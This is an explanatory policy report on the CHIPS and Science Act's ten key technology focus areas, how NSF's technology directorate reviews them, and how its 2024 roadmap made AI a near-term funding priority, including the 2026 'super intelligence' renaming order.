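# The CHIPS and Science Act's key technology focus areas and the place of AI in NSF's technology directorate

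## What are the ten key technology focus areas, and what does the AI entry cover?

The key technology focus areas are a list of at most ten technologies that guides the work of the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). Congress wrote the first version of the list into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and listed artificial intelligence first. A companion list names up to five "societal, national, and geostrategic challenges" that Congress wanted the directorate to use technology to address.

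NSF is the federal agency that funds research and education across the sciences and engineering. It mostly pays others, especially universities, to do the work through grants and cooperative agreements. A Director heads the agency, the National Science Board oversees it, and its directorates divide up the funding. For most of its history, NSF has mainly funded basic research, which scientists pursue without a product in mind.

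NSF's *TIP Roadmap* (2024), a strategy report that the Act required, lists the purposes Congress gave the TIP directorate. TIP is meant to support use-inspired research, which addresses a practical need, and translational research, which carries results into products or services. It is also meant to strengthen American competitiveness by speeding up the development of key technologies, and to train a domestic workforce in them. Its programs include I-Corps, which teaches academic researchers how to turn their findings into companies, and America's Seed Fund, which funds small businesses. An Assistant Director runs TIP, approves every new program in it and reports to the NSF Director.

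The CHIPS and Science Act appropriates money for semiconductors in Division A but only authorizes funding for NSF in Division B. An authorization permits spending up to an amount, while an appropriation provides the money. In the text that the Senate passed on July 27, 2022, the *Senate Amendment to House Amendment to Senate Amendment* (2022), section 102 appropriates $50 billion to a Commerce Department fund for the chip industry, with $24 billion for fiscal year 2022 and smaller sums for each year to 2026. The provision on NSF's funding is headed "Authorization of appropriations", so Congress has to appropriate that money separately. The list of technologies, in section 10387, is also in Division B. It guides how TIP uses the money it receives but doesn't provide any funding.

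The idea of such a list predates the 2022 Act. On June 8, 2021, the Senate passed the *United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021*, a bill whose first stated purpose was to create a "Directorate for Technology and Innovation" within NSF. Section 2005 of that bill, headed "Key technology focus areas", was among the opening provisions, before the title that set up the directorate. In the 2022 Act, the drafters moved the list into the part on the directorate, added "Partnerships" to the directorate's name, and renamed the section "Challenges and focus areas", with the national problems placed before the technologies.

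### The ten areas and the five challenges

Section 10387 is codified at section 19107 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The middle column below closely follows its wording. The right-hand column gives examples from Appendix A of the roadmap of what NSF places under each heading.

| No. | Key technology focus area | Examples from NSF's Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances | Language models, computer vision, training data |
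| 2 | High performance computing, semiconductors, and advanced computer hardware and software | Processors, chip design tools, operating systems |
| 3 | Quantum information science and technology | Quantum computers, sensors and networks |
| 4 | Robotics, automation, and advanced manufacturing | Robots, autonomous vehicles, factory automation |
| 5 | Natural and anthropogenic disaster prevention or mitigation | Early warning systems, wildfire management, pandemic response |
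| 6 | Advanced communications technology and immersive technology | 5G and 6G networks, spectrum sharing, virtual reality |
| 7 | Biotechnology, medical technology, genomics, and synthetic biology | Medical devices, biomanufacturing, bioinformatics |
| 8 | Data storage, data management, distributed ledger technologies, and cybersecurity, including biometrics | Databases, privacy tools, defenses against cyberattack |
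| 9 | Advanced energy and industrial efficiency technologies, such as batteries and advanced nuclear | Energy storage, small reactors, grid equipment |
| 10 | Advanced materials science, including composites, 2D materials and related manufacturing | Lighter or stronger materials, composites |

The five challenges are US national security; manufacturing and industrial productivity; workforce development and skills gaps; climate change and environmental sustainability; and unequal access to education, opportunity or other services.

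Nine of the ten focus areas are technologies, but the fifth, disaster prevention, is a purpose that many technologies might serve. NSF counts climate adaptation as a subtopic of disaster prevention, so climate appears among both the focus areas and the five challenges. The tenth entry seems to be missing a comma between "composites" and "2D materials", and the omission also appears in the roadmap. All ten entries and all five challenges are unchanged in a copy of the U.S. Code section, *Challenges and focus areas*, that its publisher last checked for updates on August 15, 2026. However, the Code contains the "initial list", which the Director may revise without an amendment to the statute.

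### What legal force the list has

Under subsection (a), the NSF Director must identify both lists and review them every year, in consultation with TIP's Assistant Director, the National Science Board and an interagency working group. The subsection allows "not more than 5" challenges and "not more than 10" technologies. Congress's initial lists reached both limits, so a Director who wanted to add a technology would have to remove one or merge two.

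Both lists exist "to guide activities under this part", meaning the part on TIP. Guiding is much weaker than allocating or restricting. Section 10387 sets no sum, share or minimum for any area, and nothing in its text ranks the areas by priority, although AI is listed first. The guidance applies only to TIP's activities, so other NSF directorates can fund AI or any other research without regard to it.

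Section 10388, the next section of the Act, gives the list some force by referring to it. That section requires the Director to fund Regional Innovation Engines, which are large awards to groups of institutions working together in one part of the country. One of their purposes under the Act is to advance research and technology development "in key technology focus areas", so the list helps define what the program is for. But the ten areas are broad enough to leave the choice of subject open. The first ten Engines, which NSF announced in January 2024, include one on farming technology in North Dakota and one on semiconductor packaging in Florida.

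Under subsection (d), the Director must consider the technologies' impact on the challenges when updating the list of technologies. But that list "may, but is not required to," line up directly with the list of challenges. Quantum computing, for example, can remain among the ten technologies without anyone showing that it addresses a particular one of the five challenges.

Under subsection (d)(4), nothing in the section prevents the Director from making "limited investments" in technologies or areas that appear on neither list. On one reading, this simply allows exceptions and confirms that the lists were never more than advice. On another, it implies a constraint, because Congress would have had little reason to protect *limited* investments outside the lists unless it expected most of the money to stay inside them. The second reading seems to explain better why the clause is there, but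 the constraint probably makes little difference in practice. Section 10387 does not define "limited", and very little that a technology directorate might want to fund falls outside ten areas this broad. A project can also qualify through the challenges alone, so a scheme to close a skills gap is already covered, whatever technology it involves.

### What falls under the AI entry

The statutory entry reads "Artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances", and section 10387 defines none of these terms. "Autonomy" and "related advances" could be read very broadly. NSF gives a working account of the entry in Appendix A of the roadmap, dividing it into four subtopics: artificial intelligence, machine learning, the collection and curation of training data, and autonomy.

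NSF's examples of artificial intelligence are natural language processing (software that handles human language), computer vision and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Machine learning is the family of methods by which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. NSF's examples of it are deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks; reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward; and large language models. The division between the subtopics is very loose. A large language model is a form of generative AI and does natural language processing, so it fits under two of the four subtopics. This overlap matters little as long as both are in the same focus area.

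The statutory entry does not mention training data. NSF evidently treats it as one of the "related advances", which is reasonable because a machine learning system depends on the examples its developers train it on.

Appendix A also includes AI safety research in the entry. NSF says it is important to pursue research that "ensures responsible and safe AI application" by addressing AI assurance and the risks of a given use. Assurance here means establishing, with evidence, that a system will behave as its users need it to. The appendix also names security, equity, reliability, interpretability, robustness, privacy and governability. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out why a system produced a given output. Robustness is a system's capacity to keep working when the inputs are unfamiliar or when someone is trying to fool it. TIP can therefore fund work on any of these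 under the first focus area without needing the exception in (d)(4). The description treats safety as something that should accompany investment in AI rather than as a fifth subtopic, and neither the statute nor the appendix reserves anything for it.

Much of what people ordinarily associate with AI lies under other headings:

- **Chips.** Graphics processing units, the processors on which developers train most large models, belong to area 2. NSF makes the point expressly in its description of area 1. Supercomputers belong to area 2 as well, even when their workload is a language model, and so does research on algorithms and the theory of computing.
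- **Robots.** Area 4 takes in robots, a "wide range of autonomous vehicles", and the software that runs individual robots or coordinates several of them.
- **Security.** Cybersecurity belongs to area 8, although the security of AI systems themselves is among the concerns NSF lists under area 1.
- **Data.** Collecting and curating data to train a model falls under area 1. Organizing data in file systems and databases falls under area 8.

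Placing robots in area 4 makes the scope of "autonomy" in area 1 unclear. The term appears in the statutory entry and is one of the four subtopics, but Appendix A gives no examples of it under area 1 and lists self-driving vehicles and robot software under area 4. In area 1, autonomy presumably means the general study of how machines decide and act without step-by-step human direction, apart from any particular machine. A team that used reinforcement learning to train a warehouse robot could reasonably claim either area.

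None of this binds NSF very tightly. According to the appendix, the agency drew up the subtopics "to inform analysis of investment opportunities", and they don't have the force of a regulation. They do matter when counting the directorate's AI spending, because a total for area 1 leaves out spending on chips and robots.

### "Super intelligence" and the statutory entry

TIP's recent documents may call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs executive departments and agencies to use these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. *Executive Order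 Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives a full account of the order.

The order uses "super intelligence" to mean the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term" artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". An ordinary spam filter would seem to meet it, whereas in the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities.

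The order has no legal effect on the focus areas. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and this order does not purport to. The first entry in section 10387 still begins with "Artificial intelligence", and the new term adds no technology because it has the same scope as an existing definition. NSF does not need to rewrite its 2024 roadmap either, because the roadmap predates the order. The order does change the terms used in new documents. Wiley expects "SI" to appear in guidance documents and in solicitations, which are agencies' invitations for proposals, so a future TIP call for work on super intelligence could well fall under the entry that Congress labeled artificial intelligence.

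Agencies have applied the order unevenly so far. Giella found that they mostly comply but still use both terms, sometimes on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but writes "AI" four times further down. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

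Congress could still change the statutory wording. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). According to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), the submission must propose legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence and address possible changes to existing statutory references to AI and any further executive action. Wiley lists the CHIPS and Science Act among the laws that such a proposal might affect. The deadline passed on November 28, 2026, and no submission had been reported by early December, though Kratsios may have made one without announcing it. Any bill would also meet resistance. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI" unless it was referring to a frontier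 language model at or near actual superintelligence.

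## How must the list be reviewed, and has it changed?

The NSF Director must review the list of technologies every year and update it "as appropriate". NSF kept all ten areas in its 2024 roadmap and still described them as current in June 2025, when it asked the public which areas to revise, drop or add. The agency has had no confirmed Director since April 2025. A year later, the Trump administration dismissed every sitting member of the National Science Board, which the Director is supposed to consult.

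### Who carries out the annual review

Two subsections of section 10387 require the review, with slight differences. Subsection (a) covers both the technologies and the challenges, while subsection (e) covers only the technologies. Under subsection (e), as worded in the U.S. Code, the Director acts "in coordination with" the interagency working group and consults the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the Director of the FBI. Subsection (a) also requires the Director to consult TIP's Assistant Director and the National Science Board, whom subsection (e) does not mention.

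The natural way to reconcile the subsections is to apply both, so a Director who wants to change the list of technologies must hear from everyone named in either. Coordination presumably requires more than consultation, but section 10387 defines neither term and gives nobody a veto.

A separate provision, section 10651 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 19251), requires the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to establish the working group or designate an existing one. The Director must act through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The group has eleven named members: the NSF Director; the secretaries of Commerce, Energy, Defense, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services; the heads of NASA, the White House budget office and the National Economic Council; and the intelligence and FBI directors,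 who therefore have two ways to take part in the review.

OSTP's formal role is to convene the group. Its Director can add members and extend the group's scope to other research programs. But section 10651 names no chair, does not list the OSTP Director as a member, and gives OSTP no power to approve or reject a change to the focus areas.

The Act is unclear about who reviews the list. Section 10651 requires the working group to "carry out the annual reviews and updates", while section 10387(e) gives that job to the NSF Director. The group is probably meant to do much of the work and the Director to decide, because only the Director has the express power to add or delete an area. If agencies disagree while carrying out the group's activities, the President makes the final decision, which on paper could include whether a technology belongs on the list.

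Congress also required the group to do a one-time review of federal programs in the focus areas, looking for duplication and possible joint funding, and to report back within 180 days of the Act (by early February 2023).

### What can justify a change

In each annual review, the Director must consider the technologies' potential impact on the five challenges and input from relevant industries and other stakeholders. The Director may, but need not, draw on two OSTP documents and other material, such as forecasts of technology trends from the defense and intelligence agencies. Subsection (e) assigns no particular weight to any of these considerations and contains no test that a technology must pass to stay on the list.

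Within the limit of ten, the Director may add or delete areas "in light of shifting national needs or competitive threats to the United States". The reasons can include the United States or another country having "advanced or fallen behind" in a technology. The wording does not specify how the list should change in either case, so a Director could defend almost any choice. An American lead in AI, for instance, could be a reason to drop the area because it no longer needs help from a fairly small federal directorate, or to keep it because rivals are trying to close the gap.

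A change to the list would also have some effect outside TIP. Subsection (e) provides for the list "for purposes of this division", meaning all of Division B, and other provisions there use it. For example, the working group coordinates the Department of Energy's activities in the focus areas, so adding or deleting a technology would change what the group must coordinate.

### The reports that must follow

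Subsection (f) requires the Director to send Congress a report at the end of each annual review. The report must list the technologies and challenges, give the rationale for selecting them, and explain NSF's role in advancing the technologies. It must also cover TIP's activities and partnerships with the private sector, and the impact of any changes, including on academic researchers. The report is required even if nothing changes, so a decision to keep AI on the list needs a written rationale, as a decision to remove it would.

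Subsection (f) does not require NSF to publish the report, though Congress told OSTP to put its reports on a public website. NSF could send the report to Congress without the public seeing it, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether NSF has complied.

Subsection (h) also requires an outside review of both lists. By August 9, 2027, the Director must contract for the review with the National Academies, the private nonprofit institutions that advise the government on science. Section 10387 sets no deadline for finishing the review.

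The Academies would assess how NSF selects the areas and whether they serve TIP's purposes, and would look for critical new fields. They would also examine whether federal investment in the areas has produced new domestic manufacturing capacity and jobs, whether education and training support work in those areas, and how leadership is divided among the United States, its allies and China. The question about manufacturing and jobs would be the hardest to answer, because reviewers would have to separate the effect of federal research money from everything else that affects factories and employment. This would be especially difficult for AI, where private companies do so much of the development.

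### OSTP's strategy and four-yearly review

The two OSTP documents that the NSF Director may consider come from sections 6615 and 6615b of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. Under section 6615b, OSTP must complete a "comprehensive examination" of national science and technology strategy every four years. The first was due by December 31, 2023, and the next is due by the end of 2027. Each review must assess global competition, research priorities, the scientific workforce, regional innovation and policies that hinder research, among other subjects, and OSTP must report on it to Congress.

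Under section 6615, the U.S. Code's *National science and technology strategy* provision, OSTP must submit a national strategy by the end of the year after the one in which it completes a review. A review finished on time in 2023 would have made the strategy due by the end of 2024, but a late review delays the strategy's deadline too. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Highlights* describes the strategy as the "more concrete" of the two documents, with recommendations for particular programs.

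The arrangement is slightly circular because the strategy must set out objectives for keeping American leadership "in the key technology focus areas", and the NSF Director may then use the strategy to decide what those areas should be. In a well-run system, officials would use each document to correct the other, but they could just as easily copy the list from one to the other.

*Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report by OSTP Director Michael Kratsios that the White House published in July 2026, does not appear to be the four-yearly review, though it covers much of the ground that Congress assigned to that review, including the obstacles to research, the workforce and the route from discovery to manufacturing. Kratsios presents the report as an answer to a letter that President Trump sent him on March 26, 2025, and his letter of transmittal cites neither section 6615 nor section 6615b.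 He addresses it to the President, whereas both statutory documents go to Congress. Its date also fits poorly, falling between the 2023 and 2027 deadlines.

So the report is probably not the statutory review, and it doesn't show that OSTP completed the one due in 2023 or wrote the strategy that should have followed. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF Director, described the Kratsios report and an accompanying budget memorandum as the "first comprehensive rethinking" of American science since 1945 (Stone, 2026). This hints that any such review made little impression, but only faintly, because Stone was promoting the administration's program.

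The report's legal status makes little difference to the focus areas, because subsection (e) allows the Director to consider "other relevant reports", and this one would qualify. It would support keeping AI on the list. Trump's letter gives artificial intelligence, quantum information science and nuclear technology as examples of critical technologies, and the existing ten areas cover all three. Kratsios makes preparing the research system for AI one of his four overarching goals.

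The budget memorandum may have more practical effect than the annual review. According to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026), federal research agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the recommendations and had to reflect the guidance in their budget submissions for fiscal year 2028. An agency that ignores such an instruction risks trouble with the White House office that reviews its budget, whereas Section 10387 sets no penalty for a missed review. By October, the National Science Foundation was announcing programs to support the Kratsios report (*NSF lays the foundation for the next generation of technologies*, 2026).

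### What NSF has done since 2022

NSF decided to keep the original list, according to its 2024 roadmap. After a public request for information in 2023 and consultations with the National Science Board and "interagency counterparts", the agency judged that the ten areas "remain critically important to U.S. economic and national security". NSF does not identify those counterparts in its account of the decision, so they may or may not include the intelligence and FBI directors.

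In the roadmap, NSF also said it would assess the key technology areas "every three years" as part of updating it, but section 10387 of the Act requires a review every year. NSF tied the three-yearly assessment to deciding which areas TIP should fund first, which is a different question from which areas belong on the list. On a charitable reading, the agency could do both, with a brief annual check on the ten areas and a deeper study of priorities every third year. A less charitable reading is that NSF folded the annual duty into a slower cycle that suited its planning.

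NSF's actions in 2025 support the charitable explanation, at least for that year. A year after the roadmap, it opened a new consultation and said in *NSF seeks input to inform key technology focus areas* (2025) that the responses would inform its "annual assessment and potential update" of the list. But by August 2026 four years had passed since the Act, enough for four annual reviews. The roadmap and the 2025 consultation account for two at most, and the consultation shows only that NSF had started one. NSF may have held others without publicizing them, since the Act requires input from industry and stakeholders but not a public call for comments.

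### The 2025 request for information

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Key Technology Focus Areas* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on June 20, 2025, and gave the public until July 21 to reply. NSF asked three questions about the contents of the list:

- which areas it should revise or refine to capture a technology critical to competitiveness;
- which areas were no longer critical, and why;
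- which missing technologies it should add, and why.

It then asked respondents to name the three most important technologies for each of five criteria: geopolitical competition, potential for significant economic growth, ability to advance national security, likelihood of talent shortages, and need for use-inspired and translational research to mature the technology. NSF limited each answer to four sentences and barred machine-generated responses.

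The ranking questions went further than the Act, which sets no order of priority, and AI could have ranked quite differently from one question to another. AI would be an obvious candidate for a high rank on geopolitical competition or economic growth. Its case is weaker on the need for translational research, because companies already spend heavily to turn AI research into products quickly, while a less commercial technology might depend much more on TIP.

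All five criteria concern competitiveness, security, talent or the maturity of a technology. None addresses climate change or unequal access to education and services, which are two of the five statutory challenges. The Director has to consider the technologies' impact on all five challenges, so the consultation could supply only part of what the annual review needs. NSF also didn't ask whether to change the challenges, although subsection (a) requires an annual review of those too. Politics may have contributed to these omissions. Alder, in *NSF seeks input on focus areas* (2025), reported that the administration had terminated hundreds of NSF grants at odds with its policies, including its campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and that dozens of the canceled awards were TIP's.

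The evidence that the list is unchanged extends only to June 2025. The U.S. Code prints only Congress's initial list, so it doesn't show whether NSF later acted on the comments or sent Congress a report under subsection (f). The headings on NSF's website don't show this either. In October 2026 its menu listed "Super Intelligence", biotechnology, quantum and the STEM workforce as major initiatives, but the menu covers the whole agency and is unrelated to the procedure in section 10387.

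### Who could change the list now

Stone signed his September 2026 statement as "Performing the Duties of the Director". Trump had announced former health official Jim O'Neill as his nominee for director in February 2026. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* that O'Neill would be the first NSF leader who is not a scientist or engineer, and that the Senate never scheduled the public hearing scientific organizations had asked for.

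The Senate health committee was due to vote on O'Neill on November 18, but its chairman, Bill Cassidy, canceled the vote that morning. Cassidy was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026). Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026) quotes a news report that the panel had "rejected" O'Neill. In both accounts, he did not advance. Quinn noted that Republicans were running out of time to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027.

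Nothing in section 10387 requires a Senate-confirmed Director to conduct the review, so Stone could presumably do it despite the vacancy. It is less clear whether a temporary head would want to remove a technology that Congress chose.

The Board is a bigger obstacle. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 sitting members by email, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). The Board normally has 25 members, whom the president appoints to staggered six-year terms. A news search in early December 2026 found no replacements, though that doesn't prove the seats are still empty. If they are, Stone could still satisfy subsection (e) by coordinating with the working group and consulting the intelligence and FBI directors, but he would have no Board to consult under subsection (a).

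## How did TIP's roadmap make AI a near-term priority?

In its 2024 roadmap, TIP named AI as one of four technology areas in which it would concentrate new, targeted investments over the next three years. It had decided its budget was too small to make a real difference in all ten areas at once. An outside contractor analyzed the risks to American competitiveness in each area, and TIP then judged where its kinds of funding would help most. NSF published the criteria for that analysis but not the results for each area.

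### What section 10399 required

In the roadmap, NSF combined two documents that Congress required in section 10399 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 19119), presenting a five-year vision to guide three years of investment. Subsection (b) required the NSF Director to send Congress, by August 9, 2023, a roadmap of the strategic vision that would guide TIP's investment decisions for three years. Subsection (c) required a report with a five-year vision for the directorate by the same date and every three years after that. The report must also explain how NSF will increase research and education funding for underrepresented groups and regions, and how TIP will keep federally funded research secure.

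The published roadmap describes awards that NSF announced in January 2024, so the agency finished this version at least five months after Congress's deadline. NSF was already unlikely to finish on time, because it was accepting public comments on the roadmap until July 27, 2023, 13 days before the deadline (NSF, 2023).

Section 10399 did not direct NSF to favor some focus areas over others. NSF said it chose among them because "current budget levels constrain the ability of TIP" to advance competitiveness significantly in all ten at once. It described the choice as "staging", meaning TIP would start with a few areas and move into others if money allowed. Barfield (2024), in *The National Science Foundation*, called this a substantial reduction from the ten areas that Congress had mandated. That is fair for TIP's new targeted programs but less so for the directorate as a whole, because several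 of its established programs, including I-Corps and America's Seed Fund, are largely technology-agnostic and still take proposals from all ten areas.

### How TIP narrowed ten areas to four

Work on the roadmap began with a request for information (RFI) that ran from April to July 2023. NSF later posted the questions and answers in *TIP Roadmap RFI Responses*. It asked what evidence should guide priorities, which technologies were best suited to use-inspired and translational research, and which areas were likely to need the most workers over the next one to five years. It also asked which technologies missing from the list deserved early investment and, in a question that could have counted against AI, which research topics it could reasonably expect others to fund, "making them less critical for TIP funding."

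NSF received more than 200 responses and had the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, analyze them under an existing contract for a federally funded research center. MITRE used the responses together with national policy documents and outside studies.

The analysis used a framework of nine "dimensions of competitiveness". For each one, the analysts considered what could go wrong over the next five years.

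| Dimension | Risk considered |
|---|---|
| Market size | The market proves small or never materializes |
| Capital flows | Investment is too scarce or too slow to reach production at scale |
| Workforce talent and skills | Too few people can design, make, operate and maintain the products |
| Workforce equity and opportunity | People have unequal access to the training and careers involved |
| Supply chain and manufacturing | Domestic capacity is lacking or the supply chain is immature |
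| Infrastructure for translational research | Testbeds, networks or data repositories are missing |
| Governance and regulation | Products must meet rules or changing standards before wide deployment |
| American leadership | The US fails to gain or keep a leading position in the world market |
| National security | The US fails to realize the technology's strategic benefits |

The ten areas and nine dimensions form a grid of 90 cells. For each cell, according to NSF, TIP identified the main vulnerabilities, the timelines and the conditions that affect American competitiveness. From this, TIP formed a view of which technologies most urgently needed support.

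Besides urgency, TIP looked for investments that would reduce the risks, suit its funding tools and serve at least one of its core objectives: building regional innovation, advancing key technologies and training workers. Its tools include research grants, testing and prototyping facilities, prize competitions and fellowships. A severe risk that only a new factory or a change in trade policy could reduce would therefore have been a poor match for TIP. It also considered what other federal agencies were already funding.

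TIP chose AI (area 1 on the statutory list), biotechnology (area 7), advanced communications (area 6), and data storage and management (area 8, which includes cybersecurity) as its near-term priorities. The area names are shortened here.

### Why AI and not chips or clean energy

Semiconductors are the most surprising omission, because NSF acknowledged in the roadmap that AI could not keep advancing without progress in semiconductors and high-performance computing. But NSF also said that TIP had taken account of federal spending on domestic chip capacity under the CHIPS and Science Act, and on clean energy under the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act and the Inflation Reduction Act. NSF never states that this spending ruled out areas 2 and 9, but it is hard to see why else it would single out those three laws.

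The difference in scale makes the decision understandable. NSF contributed $45.6 million to the 24 awards it made with four companies through their Future of Semiconductors program (NSF, 2025). That is less than 0.1% of the Commerce Department's $50 billion chip fund.

The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a group of scholars funded by TIP, recommended in *Securing America's Future* that the United States spend more on next-generation semiconductor devices than the CHIPS and Science Act provided, because existing funding could not support a broad enough range of approaches. The size of the chip fund is therefore a weaker reason for TIP to stay out of early device research than to stay out of manufacturing.

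AI had no comparable federal law behind it, but it had plenty of private investment. In NSF's account, the final check on other funders covers only federal agencies. Private money enters the analysis mainly through the capital-flows dimension. AI must have looked fairly safe on that dimension, so the case for it presumably rested on others.

NSF lists vulnerabilities for AI in five areas: a workforce with pathways open to all communities, supply chains, access to research infrastructure, the speed at which people apply AI, and the trustworthiness of the systems. Heavy commercial spending doesn't necessarily fix these problems. For example, a company that builds a very large computing cluster for its own models does little for a university team that can't afford to test a model.

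AI also gave TIP a way to support work in areas it had left off its short list. NSF expected AI to speed up discovery in biotechnology, semiconductors, advanced energy and advanced materials, and it says the framework "implicitly" accounted for dependencies between areas. A grant to design new materials with AI counts toward a near-term priority, even though materials science is not one itself. This is probably the best argument for including AI among the four priorities, but it also makes them less clearly separate from the other areas.

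### The five kinds of AI investment

The roadmap lists five "potential" AI investments, without budgets or dates. The first would apply AI in particular fields, such as biotechnology, advanced materials and advanced manufacturing. The second would help researchers assemble high-quality datasets for training specialized models, which they might share through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal effort to give researchers access to computing and data.

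Third, TIP could support testbeds, where researchers and companies try out AI-based products under realistic conditions. Fourth, groups from several sectors could develop methods for responsible AI. The fifth proposal is to train workers through community colleges, retraining and practical experience, and by adding AI and data science to traditional courses of study.

The roadmap addresses safety evaluation mainly through the testbeds, which NSF hoped would encourage "robust safety evaluations" and help products reach users sooner. The broader responsible AI proposal covers methods for building safety, trust, transparency and accountability into systems "in the context of practical use cases". NSF also wanted workforce programs to teach responsible and ethical AI. NSF treated trustworthiness partly as a matter of competitiveness, which makes some sense because customers may be slow to adopt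 systems they don't trust.

But safety had no clear place in the earlier step, when TIP compared the ten areas. None of the nine dimensions directly concerns the harm a technology might cause. Even the national security dimension is about the danger of *failing to benefit* from a technology. An analyst could therefore have rated AI as urgent without asking whether AI systems were safe. Section 10398 of the Act requires the Director to ensure that TIP's priorities take ethical, legal and societal considerations into account. Apart from the dimension on workforce equity, NSF doesn't explain how the framework did this.

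NSF said that TIP's biotechnology investments would include "considerations of and requirements for biosafety and biosecurity", but it made no equivalent commitment to require safety work in AI projects. A TIP program could therefore follow the AI part of the roadmap without requiring any safety tests. The difference may exist because biology laboratories have long-established safety rules that a funder can adopt.

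### Why nobody outside can check the ranking

The roadmap doesn't include scores for any of the ten areas or weights for the nine dimensions, and it doesn't show how TIP combined the risk analysis with its judgment about funding tools. So a reader can't tell whether AI came first by a wide margin or barely made the top four.

The missing weights matter because a technology can have high risk on one dimension and low risk on another. High risk is a reason to invest, so AI's large market and ready supply of capital would tend to lower its priority, while intense foreign competition would raise it. An analyst who cared mostly about capital might have preferred a technology that investors were neglecting. Quantum technology could plausibly have displaced one of the four under some weights, but NSF gives no specific reason for leaving it out.

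NSF posted the public comments online after removing responses it did not have permission to share, along with blank, irrelevant and objectionable entries. Readers can use the remaining comments to gauge support for AI, but not to learn how MITRE weighed that support against the policy documents and outside studies.

The choice of AI is unsurprising, since most plausible methods would probably have put it near the top. NSF's secrecy, or perhaps just its brevity, matters more for the areas it passed over, because their supporters have no published finding to dispute.

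### TIP's attempts to forecast technology

TIP knew it lacked good tools for this kind of decision. In its first *Annual Report* to Congress on TIP's work, NSF described a cycle of forecasting, roadmapping, investing and assessing. The NNCTA was an early attempt at forecasting. TIP funded it in September 2022 as a yearlong pilot costing nearly $4 million.

The network found no mature field of national technology strategy and no widely agreed field of "critical technology assessment". It proposed a permanent body that would have done rapid assessments and supported TIP's roadmapping. The body was modeled partly on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where program managers serve limited terms and have wide freedom to choose problems.

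AI was one of the network's test cases. The network's researchers used publications, patents, labor statistics and census data to study how AI was affecting science, companies and workers. They concluded that AI could substantially increase discovery, productivity and employment, but that many scientific fields were not yet benefiting. Companies further along in adopting AI were growing in revenue and employment, with the gains concentrated in large firms and a few regions. These figures alone don't show that AI caused the growth, since successful companies can also better afford to adopt it.

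The network's recommendations included collaborations between AI experts and other scientists, a National AI Research Resource and AI programs at community colleges. All three resemble proposals in the roadmap. But the research questions in NNCTA's *Demonstrations of How Analytics Can Inform National Technology Strategy* concerned what to do within AI, semiconductors and other fields. The network did not test whether a dollar would do more good in AI than in quantum technology or robotics, which was the choice TIP faced.

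Its successor, Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO), addresses that question more directly. NSF launched APTO in June 2023 as a $30 million program and later chose five awardees, which could receive up to $51.4 million over five years. They are Northwestern University, the University of Chicago and three companies, Artemis Intelligence, Insilicom and Macrocosm. According to NSF's *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)*, they are to build causal models of what a technology can do, how much of it industry produces and how widely people use it. A successful model would reproduce past developments and predict how a given investment would change future ones.

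APTO has so far produced funded projects and work in progress, but no published forecast that TIP is known to have used in choosing its priorities. According to one award's abstract, reproduced by HigherGov, the ability to predict which research will lead to successful applications "remains elusive". A researcher's project page, *APTO* (2025), describes measures and predictive models that a team was still building. NSF has archived the funding call, which shows only that the competition is over. The awards run for five years, so the lack of results isn't a failure yet, but APTO came too late to help with the 2024 choice of AI.

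TIP also commissioned a study from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on technical questions. According to NSF's *TIP Emerging Technology*, the group looked for specific opportunities in advanced materials. Advanced materials are not among the four near-term areas, and the study has little bearing on AI.

### What the impact reports and outside assessment add

Section 10399 also requires a yearly report to Congress on the projects TIP supports. The second report, dated August 2025, covers August 2023 to August 2024. In it, NSF says the roadmap "is guiding" TIP's investments. NSF also highlights four new technology-specific funding opportunities: one in wireless networks, two in biotechnology and one in privacy-preserving data sharing. They fit the four priorities well. None was primarily an AI program, although one of the biotechnology programs was for AI-based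 protein design.

The timing makes it less clear that the roadmap guided these choices. Three of the four opportunities opened in February and March 2024. NSF apparently published the roadmap later, since Barfield dated the announcement to only "several weeks" before late September. TIP may have been following a draft, or the roadmap may have partly described decisions the directorate had already made.

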